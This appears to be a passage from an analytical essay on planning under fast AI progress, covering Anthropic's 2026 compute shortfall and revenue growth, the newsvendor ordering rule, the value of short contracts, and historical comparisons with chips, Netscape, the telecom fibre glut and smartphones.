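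By May, Anthropic was short of compute. Amodei told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold yearly growth and had seen 80-fold, according to VentureBeat. (In February he had described the plan a little more modestly.) The 80-fold figure is annualised, meaning that it shows what would happen if the first quarter's pace lasted all year. Growth by a factor of G in a year is growth by G^(1/4) in a quarter, so the two rates are

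80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 and 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8.

After three months, revenue was about 1.7 times what tenfold annual growth would have produced, not eight times. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes what followed. The company grew about threefold in that quarter, not 80-fold as the title states.

An excess of 70% was still enough to cause trouble, because most of the capacity Anthropic had ordered was not due until late 2026 or early 2027. Customers complained about tighter usage limits, and some said they were cancelling, though software bugs had also made the product worse. In May Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, which gave it about 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. The data centre was available because xAI had overestimated demand for its chatbot, Grok.

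### What growth followed

The table compares Anthropic's reported annualised revenue with a smooth tenfold yearly rise from $9 billion. The April comparison assumes a mid-month date.

| Date | Reported | Smooth tenfold growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | $17 billion | 1.7 |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $23 billion | 2.0 |
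| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | $34 billion | 1.9 |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $51 billion | 1.4 |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | $61 billion | 1.3 |

The first two figures come from VentureBeat, the May figure from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the July figure from the forecasting company FutureSearch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the October figure, which TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports was $10 billion higher than a month before. All the figures rely on Anthropic's internal data. OpenAI has argued that the April figure was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies.

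If the first quarter's pace had continued, annualised revenue would have been heading for $720 billion by December. Anyone who bought compute on that basis in April would have made the mistake Amodei had described in February. To grow tenfold over the year, Anthropic needs annualised revenue of only $90 billion at the end of December, 11% more than it had in October. The yearly forecast may therefore turn out to be quite good, but the customers came in spring and much of the compute was not due until winter.

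Growth had slowed sharply by the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If sustained for a year, the first increase would mean about 36-fold growth and the second less than fivefold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests as reasons that customers disliked some of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that people may use less AI in summer. He expected growth to pick up again. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for the company's products may be nearing saturation. The 14% rise in October supports Mowshowitz's view, though one month is even weaker evidence than one quarter.

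Anthropic could not have worked out exactly how much compute it needed from a good revenue forecast alone. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.4 times as high, according to figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). (An S-1 is the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Efficiency and prices both affect how much revenue a company earns per dollar spent serving customers, so a buyer of compute has to forecast them too.

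Buying compute at short notice was expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so short-term compute alone did not cause the loss.

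Compute's share of revenue still rose from 48% to 58%, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). That implies a bill of about $9.8 billion for the quarter, roughly half of it for short-term capacity. Anthropic hasn't said how much extra it paid for that capacity, but if short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion. A company that made a profit the quarter before can survive that, but Amodei couldn't say the same of buying $1 trillion of compute too early. His caution looks sensible so far, although the accounts can't show how many customers went to OpenAI in the spring and stayed there.

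### The newsvendor rule

Amodei's decision resembles a textbook problem about a street seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. Let cᵤ be the profit lost on each unit of unmet demand, cₒ the money lost on each unsold unit, and F(Q) the probability that demand will be Q or less.

If the seller adds one more paper to an order of Q, there is a chance of 1 − F(Q) that somebody buys it, which brings in cᵤ. There is a chance of F(Q) that nobody does, which costs cₒ. Adding papers pays until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

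cᵤ × (1 − F(Q)) = cₒ × F(Q), so F(Q) = cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ).

When running short costs as much as having leftovers, the best order is the median forecast. When running short costs three times as much, the best order is large enough to meet demand in 75% of cases.

Suppose a small AI company rents racks of chips for a year and has no other costs. Each rack costs $1 million, which the company pays whether or not customers use it, and brings in $4 million if they do. Then cᵤ is $3 million, cₒ is $1 million and the target is 75%. The table shows a made-up demand forecast and the company's profit for two possible orders.

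| Demand | Probability | Cumulative probability | Profit with 300 racks | Profit with 500 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 racks | 20% | 20% | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 200 racks | 30% | 50% | $500 million | $300 million |
| 300 racks | 20% | 70% | $900 million | $700 million |
| 500 racks | 20% | 90% | $900 million | $1,500 million |
| 1,000 racks | 10% | 100% | $900 million | $1,500 million |

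An order of 300 racks falls just short of the 75% target, so the rule gives 500. Average profit is $660 million with 500 racks and $620 million with 300.

Now suppose the company has only $50 million in cash and can't borrow. If it orders 500 racks, it has a 20% chance of losing $100 million and going bankrupt, which would also cost it all its later profits. If those profits are worth V, ordering 500 racks is worth $660 million − 0.2V on average. Ordering 300 is better whenever V is more than $200 million, which is less than a third of one average year's profit. Counting each unsold rack as a $2 million loss instead of $1 million lowers the target to 60% and gives the same answer.

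High profit margins are a reason to order a lot of compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, so each unit it lacked probably cost it a good deal in lost sales. The risk of ruin still gave it reason to order less than its margin alone would suggest.

The least reliable input is the probability of each level of demand. Many of AI Digest's respondents gave forecasts of AI companies' revenue that were too low, and were too confident in them. A company that aims to meet demand 75% of the time will run short much more than 25% of the time if its forecasts are too low.

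### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

The small company could order less if it knew it could rent more later. If extra racks were always available at short notice for $1.5 million each, the company would no longer lose the sale when it ran short. Running short would instead cost $0.5 million per rack, the difference between the two prices. The target would fall to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and the best order would fall from 500 racks to 200. Average profit would rise to $920 million, and the company would still make $200 million in the worst case.

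This works only if somebody else has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. There may be less to rent if their share grows. If all developers underestimate demand in the same year, short-term prices will also rise just when they need extra racks.

A rental contract with an early exit moves the risk of low demand from the renter to the data centre's owner. The investment site inter.capital describes one of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could get out of a commitment of up to $45 billion for less than $4 billion. SpaceX could also take the data centres back for its own models, so Anthropic can't rely on having them in 2028.

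Most of Anthropic's contracts are less flexible. By November, it had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Some contracts are "take or pay", so the buyer pays a minimum even if it uses less. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, which is 87% of October's annualised revenue. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To cover those payments alone, Anthropic's annual revenue would have to grow by almost half from October's level.

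Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customer contracts in June covered about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic now offers businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. These deals shift part of the forecasting problem to customers, who have to guess how much AI they will need.

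Investors and lenders also carry some of the risk. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. That would cover nearly two years of compute payments at next year's level. A forecasting error would first use up shareholders' money, and would bankrupt the company only if it were much larger or lasted longer. Amodei could afford to order more in November than in February partly because Anthropic had this money.

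Lenders have tried to limit how much they could lose. In a study of how developers pay for compute, Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips, led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo. They will pay it out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic stopped paying early on, the lenders would have lent only part of the money and could claim the chips already delivered. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover part of any shortfall, up to a fixed limit.

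Suppliers are also financing their own sales. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, buy from it and compete with it. If demand for AI fell, they could lose money on their loans, shares and data centres in the same year, so spreading the risk among these companies protects them less than it seems to.

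When customers rent computing capacity from a cloud company, the cloud company still has to forecast demand far ahead. Oracle has $248 billion of data-centre leases that run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five (Fortune, 2026). A customer who is unsure about 2032 can let the contract end, but Oracle will then have to find someone else to use the building for another ten years or more.

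### What a short contract is worth

Smaller companies face the same choice whenever a supplier offers a discount for a longer commitment. Suppose the invoice start-up needs software to handle customers' questions. A three-year contract costs $100,000 a year. A one-year contract costs $120,000, and the founders expect they could renew it at that price. They also think there is a 50% chance that in a year an AI agent will do the same job for $40,000 a year.

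The founders choose a contract now and find out after a year whether the agent is good enough. Only the one-year contract lets them act on what they learn. The table gives the total cost over three years.

| Choice now | Agent is good enough | Agent is not good enough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| One-year contract, then choose again | $200,000 | $360,000 | $280,000 |

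The start-up pays $20,000 extra in the first year for the option to switch. On average it saves $20,000 overall, even though it pays more half the time. If p is the chance that the agent is good enough, the one-year contract costs $360,000 − $160,000 × p on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 37.5%. The founders only need to know whether the chance is clearly above or below that figure, so they can decide without a precise forecast.

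Switching costs reduce the value of the option. If moving old conversations and retraining staff cost $60,000, p would have to be above 60%. If nobody had time to test the agent, the start-up would renew automatically every year and pay $60,000 extra for an option to switch that it never used.

The founders may also be wrong about the renewal price. If the supplier charged $160,000 in the second and third years whenever the agent wasn't good enough, the one-year contract would cost $320,000 on average and the three-year contract would be better. A long contract limits a buyer's ability to switch, but it also protects the buyer against higher prices. Anthropic learned this when it had to buy compute at short notice while supply was limited.

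Short contracts are usually better for AI models themselves, because the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. A three-year deal at 20% off today's price for a particular model could look expensive within months. A 20% discount on whatever the supplier charges at the time, for any of its models, is much safer. A minimum spend could still cause trouble if the start-up later finds that a cheaper rival reads delivery notes just as well.

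The same method works for hiring. A contractor might cost $9,000 a month and a permanent support specialist $6,000. If the founders think AI may take over the work in four months, paying the contractor an extra $12,000 could easily cost less than hiring and then dismissing an employee. If the work lasts two years, the contractor costs $72,000 more.

### What the usual planning advice costs

Advice on planning during fast AI progress usually includes short contracts and a few other methods. The leaders quoted earlier mostly support this advice with their own experience. None of them compares companies that follow it with similar companies that don't, so readers have to judge each method by how it is likely to work.

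Monthly reviews are good for catching changes that appear within a month, such as a model that reads smudged notes better. They are less useful for erratic figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 9% in August and September together, then by 14% in October alone. A manager who adjusted the compute order every month might have cut it in September and raised it in October, even though the data centres would not be ready for a year or more.

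Reviews also take time. If all 20 people at the start-up spent half a day a month on them, the reviews would take 120 working days a year, more than half of one person's job. Three people with a short list of figures could probably review the plan just as well. Deciding in advance what would change the plan would also help. The founders might agree to drop their handwriting feature only if a general agent reads 99% of their test notes correctly, so that one impressive demonstration doesn't lead them to cancel it.

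Ranking decisions by how much they would cost to reverse helps a company decide where to forecast carefully. Suppose the handwriting feature has a 50% chance of being a mistake and would cost $20,000 to abandon, while hiring the support specialist has a 30% chance of being a mistake and would cost $80,000 to undo. The expected losses are $10,000 and $24,000, so the founders should think longer about the hire even though it is more likely to succeed.

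However, a decision can become harder to reverse without anyone noticing. Changing models may take a day at first, but several weeks once the team has written a year's worth of instructions and checks to suit one model's behavior. A company can also favor reversible decisions too much. In the newsvendor example, an order of 100 racks could never lose money, but it would earn $300 million a year, compared with an average of $620 million for an order of 300.

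Building for the next model, as Weil advised, helps with lead time. If a product takes six months to build and the model it needs arrives in six months, a company that waits for the model will launch half a year late. But a start-up that builds early has to pay its staff until the model comes. With $400,000 in the bank and costs of $50,000 a month, it can last eight months without sales. If the model arrives four months later than forecast, which measurement error alone could explain, the delay would use up half of that money. The founders would be safer if customers already paid for a weaker version. Rivals will also get the new model on the same day, and it may be good enough that customers don't need the product.

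Some investments are useful however AI develops. The start-up's collection of old delivery notes with known answers will help it test any model, and well-organised customer data will be useful to both people and AI agents. Because these investments are easy to recommend, competitors are likely to make them too. Few are useful in every case, since even the test notes are worthless if all the customers leave.

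A company that makes only safe moves will also miss good bets. Suppose one project earns $10,000 whatever happens, while another has an 80% chance of earning $200,000 and a 20% chance of losing $50,000. The second earns $150,000 on average. A company that can survive losing $50,000 should usually choose the second project, though one that can't may be right to refuse it.

All these methods tend to favour work that shows results quickly. Connecting the start-up's product to hundreds of suppliers' accounting systems could take years, so at any monthly review, another month of that work would look less attractive than a feature two engineers can finish in three weeks. Yet those connections may be the part of the product that a model developer is least likely to copy. If the founders choose the quick feature every time, they could end up with a product that is easy to replace, even if each decision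 was sensible.

Flexible companies also depend on others that have made long commitments. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 quickly only because xAI had already built it. If every customer insisted on one-year contracts, data-centre owners would build less or charge more for the risk. They would have good reason, since building too far ahead of demand ruined several telecoms companies in the early 2000s.

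One compromise is to divide slow work into stages, as the lenders did with the loan for Anthropic's chips. The founders could spend $60,000 connecting the 20 suppliers that send the most invoices, then check whether customers who use those links renew more often before deciding whether to spend $600,000 on the rest. But a rival that commits to everything at once might finish a year earlier. The founders would also have to wait at least a year before judging the first stage, because the start-up's customers sign annual contracts.

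## Whether earlier technology sectors were easier to plan in

Founders and investors also had to plan through fast change before AI, and some of their complaints were similar to those in today's interviews. It is fairer to compare AI with those earlier sectors while they were still growing quickly. Almost any young technology would look chaotic next to Weil's database, a mature product that improves by perhaps 5% in two years.

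### Semiconductors and their shared roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he cut his forecast to a doubling about every two years, which people now call Moore's law. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Even this famously steady trend changed pace early on, though it slowed down, whereas AI progress sped up.

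At the later pace, an error in the assumed growth rate took a long time to make a chip forecast badly wrong. If two AI forecasters assume doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months, their forecasts differ by a factor of 29 after three years. Chip forecasts based on doubling times that differed in the same proportion, 24 and 12.3 months, would have differed by a factor of only 2.7. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, transistor costs also fell more steadily than was typical for a technology improving that fast.

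Chip companies could also look up what the rest of their industry expected. American companies drew up a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, which later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). It listed what each generation of chips would need, with dates up to 15 years ahead. A machine that prints finer circuits is useless without chemicals that work at the same scale, and both can take years to develop. With a shared date to work towards, a chemicals supplier was less likely to finish years before anyone could use its product, or to hold up everyone else by finishing years late.

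The roadmaps' accuracy is hard to interpret because they helped bring about what they predicted. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable and that it became a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too. But a shared expectation wasn't always enough to keep progress on schedule. In the early 2000s the roadmaps projected processor speeds above 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but faster chips ran too hot, and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz.

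*Looking to the Future*, a trade-press article, compares an old roadmap with the chips of 2016. The roadmap slightly underestimated how finely companies would print circuits. It also missed how far designers would move other components, such as memory controllers, onto the main processor. A company that sold memory controllers as separate chips could have known exactly how small transistors would become and still lost its business when another company's processor included the same function. The invoice start-up runs a similar risk with general AI agents.

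The last ITRS, published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). The trade publication HPCwire reports that the same document also forecast that Moore's law would continue for some time. These forecasts could both be true, since engineers can fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them. *More Moore* (2016), from the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), still projected seven generations of chips from 2015 to 2030, or one every two and a half years on average.

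The end of the ITRS doesn't show how much the shared schedule had contributed to progress, because progress would probably have become harder anyway. Chips were approaching physical limits, and few companies could still afford the newest factories.

AI developers have no joint schedule of this kind, so the invoice start-up can't look up the year when models will reliably read smudged delivery notes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because companies had been selling integrated circuits for about 30 years when the first roadmap appeared.

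### Computer makers in the 1980s

Microcomputer companies in the 1980s were at a stage more like AI's. In *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988) studied how top managers at four of these companies made major decisions. In a high-velocity environment, technology and competition change so fast that market information is often missing or out of date, and a mistake can put a company out of business. The successful firms analysed major decisions carefully but made them quickly. They also chose bold strategies and carried them out in small, safe steps. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt offered these findings as hypotheses for others to test.

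*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) extended the research to eight firms with 50 to 500 employees. The research team interviewed every top manager at each firm in 1984–85 and reconstructed how the firm had made one or two big decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. These decisions took six weeks to four months at four of the firms, averaging 2.4 months, and six to 18 months at the other four, averaging a year. One of the slow firms spent 12 months deciding whether to make a computer compatible with IBM's.

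The faster firms performed better. They used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives, but the information was about their current operations and competitors, and they didn't rely on forecasts. They also connected each big decision to other decisions and to detailed plans, which helped managers cope with their anxiety about the stakes. This supports only part of VandeHei's view that planning over months or years seems silly, because the fast firms distrusted forecasts but still planned.

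Eight firms are a small sample, and Eisenhardt drew her conclusions from the same cases she used to illustrate them. A thriving company may also find it easier to decide quickly. The decision times are still useful for comparison. Recently, a new model has set the AI record about every six weeks, so one or two new frontier models could appear while a firm as quick as those four made a single decision.

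Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi later compared 72 product development projects in the computer industry. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Accelerating adaptive processes*, detailed advance planning had an advantage only in mature industries, and flexible development worked better where conditions changed quickly.

Complaints about constant change were familiar by the mid-1990s. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) quote Michael Dell, founder of a large computer company, in *The art of continuous change* as saying that change was the only constant in his business. They studied the computer industry from 1993 to 1995, when it was converging with telecoms and consumer electronics and the internet was arriving.

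### Netscape and "Internet time"

People in the software industry soon called the new pace "Internet time". Cusumano and Yoffie's *Competing On Internet Time* drew on more than 50 interviews at the browser company Netscape and other firms. Ben Horowitz, whose colleague guessed that a good AI product might now last five weeks, worked at Netscape then and helped them.

Michael Toy, who managed the release of most versions of Netscape's browser, said a feature that had seemed six to nine months away could suddenly become "important yesterday". Weil made almost the same complaint about OpenAI's roadmaps nearly 30 years later. Three-quarters of the way through developing Communicator 4.0, Netscape added Netcaster, a feature that was in none of its specifications, to pre-empt Microsoft. Both Netcaster and Microsoft's version failed commercially.

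Netscape still planned, and how far ahead depended on the customer. Its browser teams aimed for a three-month release window instead of an exact date. It spent up to nine months on requirements and planning alone for some of the server products it sold to large organisations. Microsoft, its main rival, checked projects every month against three-year product plans. David Stryker, a Netscape manager, wanted every project to list what it would not try to do. He found that list the best guide when a team corrected its course every 72 hours.

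Being flexible didn't keep Netscape independent. AOL agreed to buy it in November 1998, after Microsoft had taken much of the browser market.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, wrote in *Internet growth* (about 2000) that new products and services other than the web and browsers still took about a decade to become widespread. Netscape's managers could therefore have been right about browsers while investors who expected every online business to move as quickly were wrong. Today's testimony comes mostly from software and media, so generalizing from it to other sectors carries the same risk.

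### The traffic forecast and the fibre glut

In April 1998, a paper from the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate from UUNET, a large internet carrier, that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is about 12.5-fold growth a year.

The claim was out of date by then, but it had once been roughly true. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, collected traffic figures for the main long-distance internet lines in the United States. Traffic doubled about once a year from December 1990 to December 1994, rising from 1 terabyte a month to 16. Over the next two years it jumped to about 1,500, doubling every 112 days on average. Then it went back to doubling about once a year. The last column below shows the traffic a forecaster would have expected by extending the 100-day rate from 1996.

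| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Forecast, doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

After one year the forecast was almost five times too high, even compared with the top of the estimated range, and after four years it was more than a thousand times too high.

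In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was growing about 100% a year. Two years after this better estimate was published, the head of Level 3 Communications, which sold fibre capacity, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months, and presented this as proof that supply could not keep up.

Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the length of long-distance fibre in the US grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and that better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only about fourfold.

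Fourfold is well below the 16-fold growth that four yearly doublings would produce, because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997, voice calls took up 45% of long-distance bandwidth, private lines and similar business data services another 45%, and the internet 10%. They were growing by 10%, 40% and 100% a year. Extending each rate separately for four years gives

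0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.0,

which matches what happened. The companies that overbuilt had used the wrong rate for the internet and then applied it to the whole network. Mixing growth rates may also have misled forecasters of AI revenue for 2025, though in the opposite direction.

Spending on telecoms equipment gave little warning of the crash. It grew by an average of 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). A supplier who assumed another year of 17% growth would have forecast 54% more spending in 2001 than there was.

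The exact size of the glut was disputed. According to one widely repeated figure, American networks used only 3% of their active capacity. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* traces that figure to a Merrill Lynch study from March 2001 and notes that the bank's figure for 2002 was 10.7%. Representatives of OFS Fitel, which makes fibre and had an interest in selling it, objected that an average hides the busiest hours. The objection is fair, but it can't account for most of the gap between 500-fold and fourfold.

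A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, based its business plan on traffic doubling about once a year, which was right. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits they needed. But rivals did get them, and many built cables because they believed traffic was growing far faster than it was. The extra cables made capacity cheap. Global Crossing also expanded into networks on land and got into accounting trouble, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

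Traffic itself grew steadily throughout. On the link from the United States to Switzerland's academic network, it grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, with few deviations, even though the network once tripled the link's capacity within a month. The telecoms crash is an earlier case in which use of a technology grew smoothly while the businesses built on it changed violently.

Even the true growth rate disrupted the way telephone companies planned. They were used to voice traffic growing by about 10% a year, and they sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. A customer whose traffic doubles every year needs eight times the capacity after three years, so the original line covers only a small part of the need. Odlyzko concluded that a 25-year contract was useful for about three years. He advised carriers to keep their networks simple and install spare capacity a few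 months early, because careful capacity planning was impossible at that pace.

Distrusting a sudden speed-up doesn't always improve a forecast. A forecaster who distrusted the one in internet traffic in 1998 would have been right, but Todd only half believed in AI's speed-up in early 2025, and his forecasts were much too low. The fast growth in internet traffic lasted two years, and AI has kept up its current pace for slightly longer, so the length of the record doesn't yet distinguish the two cases.

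### Smartphones as a contrast

Smartphone sales grew roughly eightfold between 2007 and 2013, but app makers could plan around a regular release schedule. Apple released its main new iPhone every autumn from 2011 to 2025 and gave developers a test version of the operating system each June. Developers had about three months to adapt, and they knew the timing a year ahead. A company that builds on AI models may get a few weeks' notice before its model is withdrawn and no notice before a better one is released.

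A regular calendar didn't make the contents of each release predictable. In June 2020 Apple announced that apps would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and it enforced the rule from April 2021. Meta, which sells targeted advertising, had ten months' warning but could not end its dependence on Apple, and it later estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

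### How well ordinary companies forecast

Rapid AI progress would do less harm to planning if companies in ordinary industries could rarely predict next year's sales anyway. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of about 1,750 American firms of many sizes, which began in 2014 and covers every major industry outside farming. Managers give several possible growth rates for their sales over the coming year and the probability of each, and the researchers compare these forecasts with the firms' actual sales growth.

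Managers' growth forecasts strongly predicted actual growth. Those who said they were less certain made larger errors, so they judged their own uncertainty realistically. Firms in Canada show the same pattern, and they revise their forecasts often, usually by small amounts.

These results give some reason to take VandeHei's six weeks seriously, because managers' stated doubts tend to be informative. But Altig and colleagues also found that uncertainty rises after a year in which a firm's sales rose or fell a lot. Axios was having an excellent year when VandeHei gave his figure. Many AI companies have been growing several times faster than Axios, and their managers would probably be unsure about next year even if the models stopped improving.

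Young companies also tend to plan over short periods, whatever their industry. In a post that doesn't mention AI, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz describes founders who plan each week as it comes until the business works. Once it does, he advises them to look three months ahead, then six, then twelve, and finally two years. So if a founder with an AI product can't see past six weeks, the reason may be that the company is new rather than that AI is changing quickly.

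Researchers disagree about how much a written plan helps at that stage. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa's *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* combined conflicting results from earlier studies of small firms. On average, firms that planned performed better, but the link was weaker in new firms than in established ones.

Some of that link could arise because capable founders are more likely to write plans. To address this, *Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?* uses data on 1,088 founders to compare those who wrote a formal plan with similar founders who didn't, and concludes that "it pays to plan". This matching can only adjust for recorded differences, so founders who write plans may still be more persistent in ways nobody measured.

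Findings also depend on the statistical method. An influential 2004 study found that formal planning made no difference to performance. *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan* re-analysed that study and found that planning affected whether firms survived, but not how profitable they were.

The founders in these studies wrote their plans before ChatGPT existed, and none of the results shows that the plans came true. Writing a plan could help a start-up survive by forcing the founders to check their costs, even if every forecast in it is wrong. Weil valued OpenAI's roadmaps for much the same reason.

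### The sectors side by side

In the table, plain entries rest on figures or documents, and entries in italics are impressions.

| Sector | Growth | Stability | Time between major releases | Lead times | Shared roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors, 1975–2016 | Transistors per chip doubled about every two years | Steady for decades | Two to three years | *Several years for a factory* | Yes, up to 15 years ahead |
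| Microcomputers, 1984–85 | Demand grew by 10% or more a year | *Unstable* | *Irregular* | *Months for a product* | *No* |
| Internet, 1990–2000 | Traffic doubled about every year | Steady except in 1995–96 | *About a year for a browser* | *Months for software, years for cables* | *No* |
| Smartphones, 2007–13 | Sales grew by about 40% a year | *Uneven* | One year | *Months for an app* | *No, but a regular calendar* |
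| AI, since 2024 | Task time horizons doubled every three to four months | Steady so far | About six weeks | One to two years for a data centre | *No* |

AI's growth rate stands out most, though the rows measure different things. A company may not be disrupted as much when traffic doubles as when the length of task that software can do doubles. The release intervals also exaggerate the contrast, because six weeks is the gap between records set by any AI developer, while the iPhone and browser figures describe one company's products.

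Lead times seem to have changed least. Data centres take about as long to build as other large construction projects, and hiring still takes months. If capability doubles every four months rather than every two years, an 18-month wait covers four and a half doublings instead of less than one. This is the best reason to think planning is harder now, but it is based on a calculation, since nobody has compared the planning errors of AI companies with those of Netscape or the microcomputer firms.

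Researchers could make part of that comparison with Altig and colleagues' survey, which has recorded sales forecasts since 2014. They could check whether software and media firms have made larger errors since ChatGPT appeared while construction and food firms have not.
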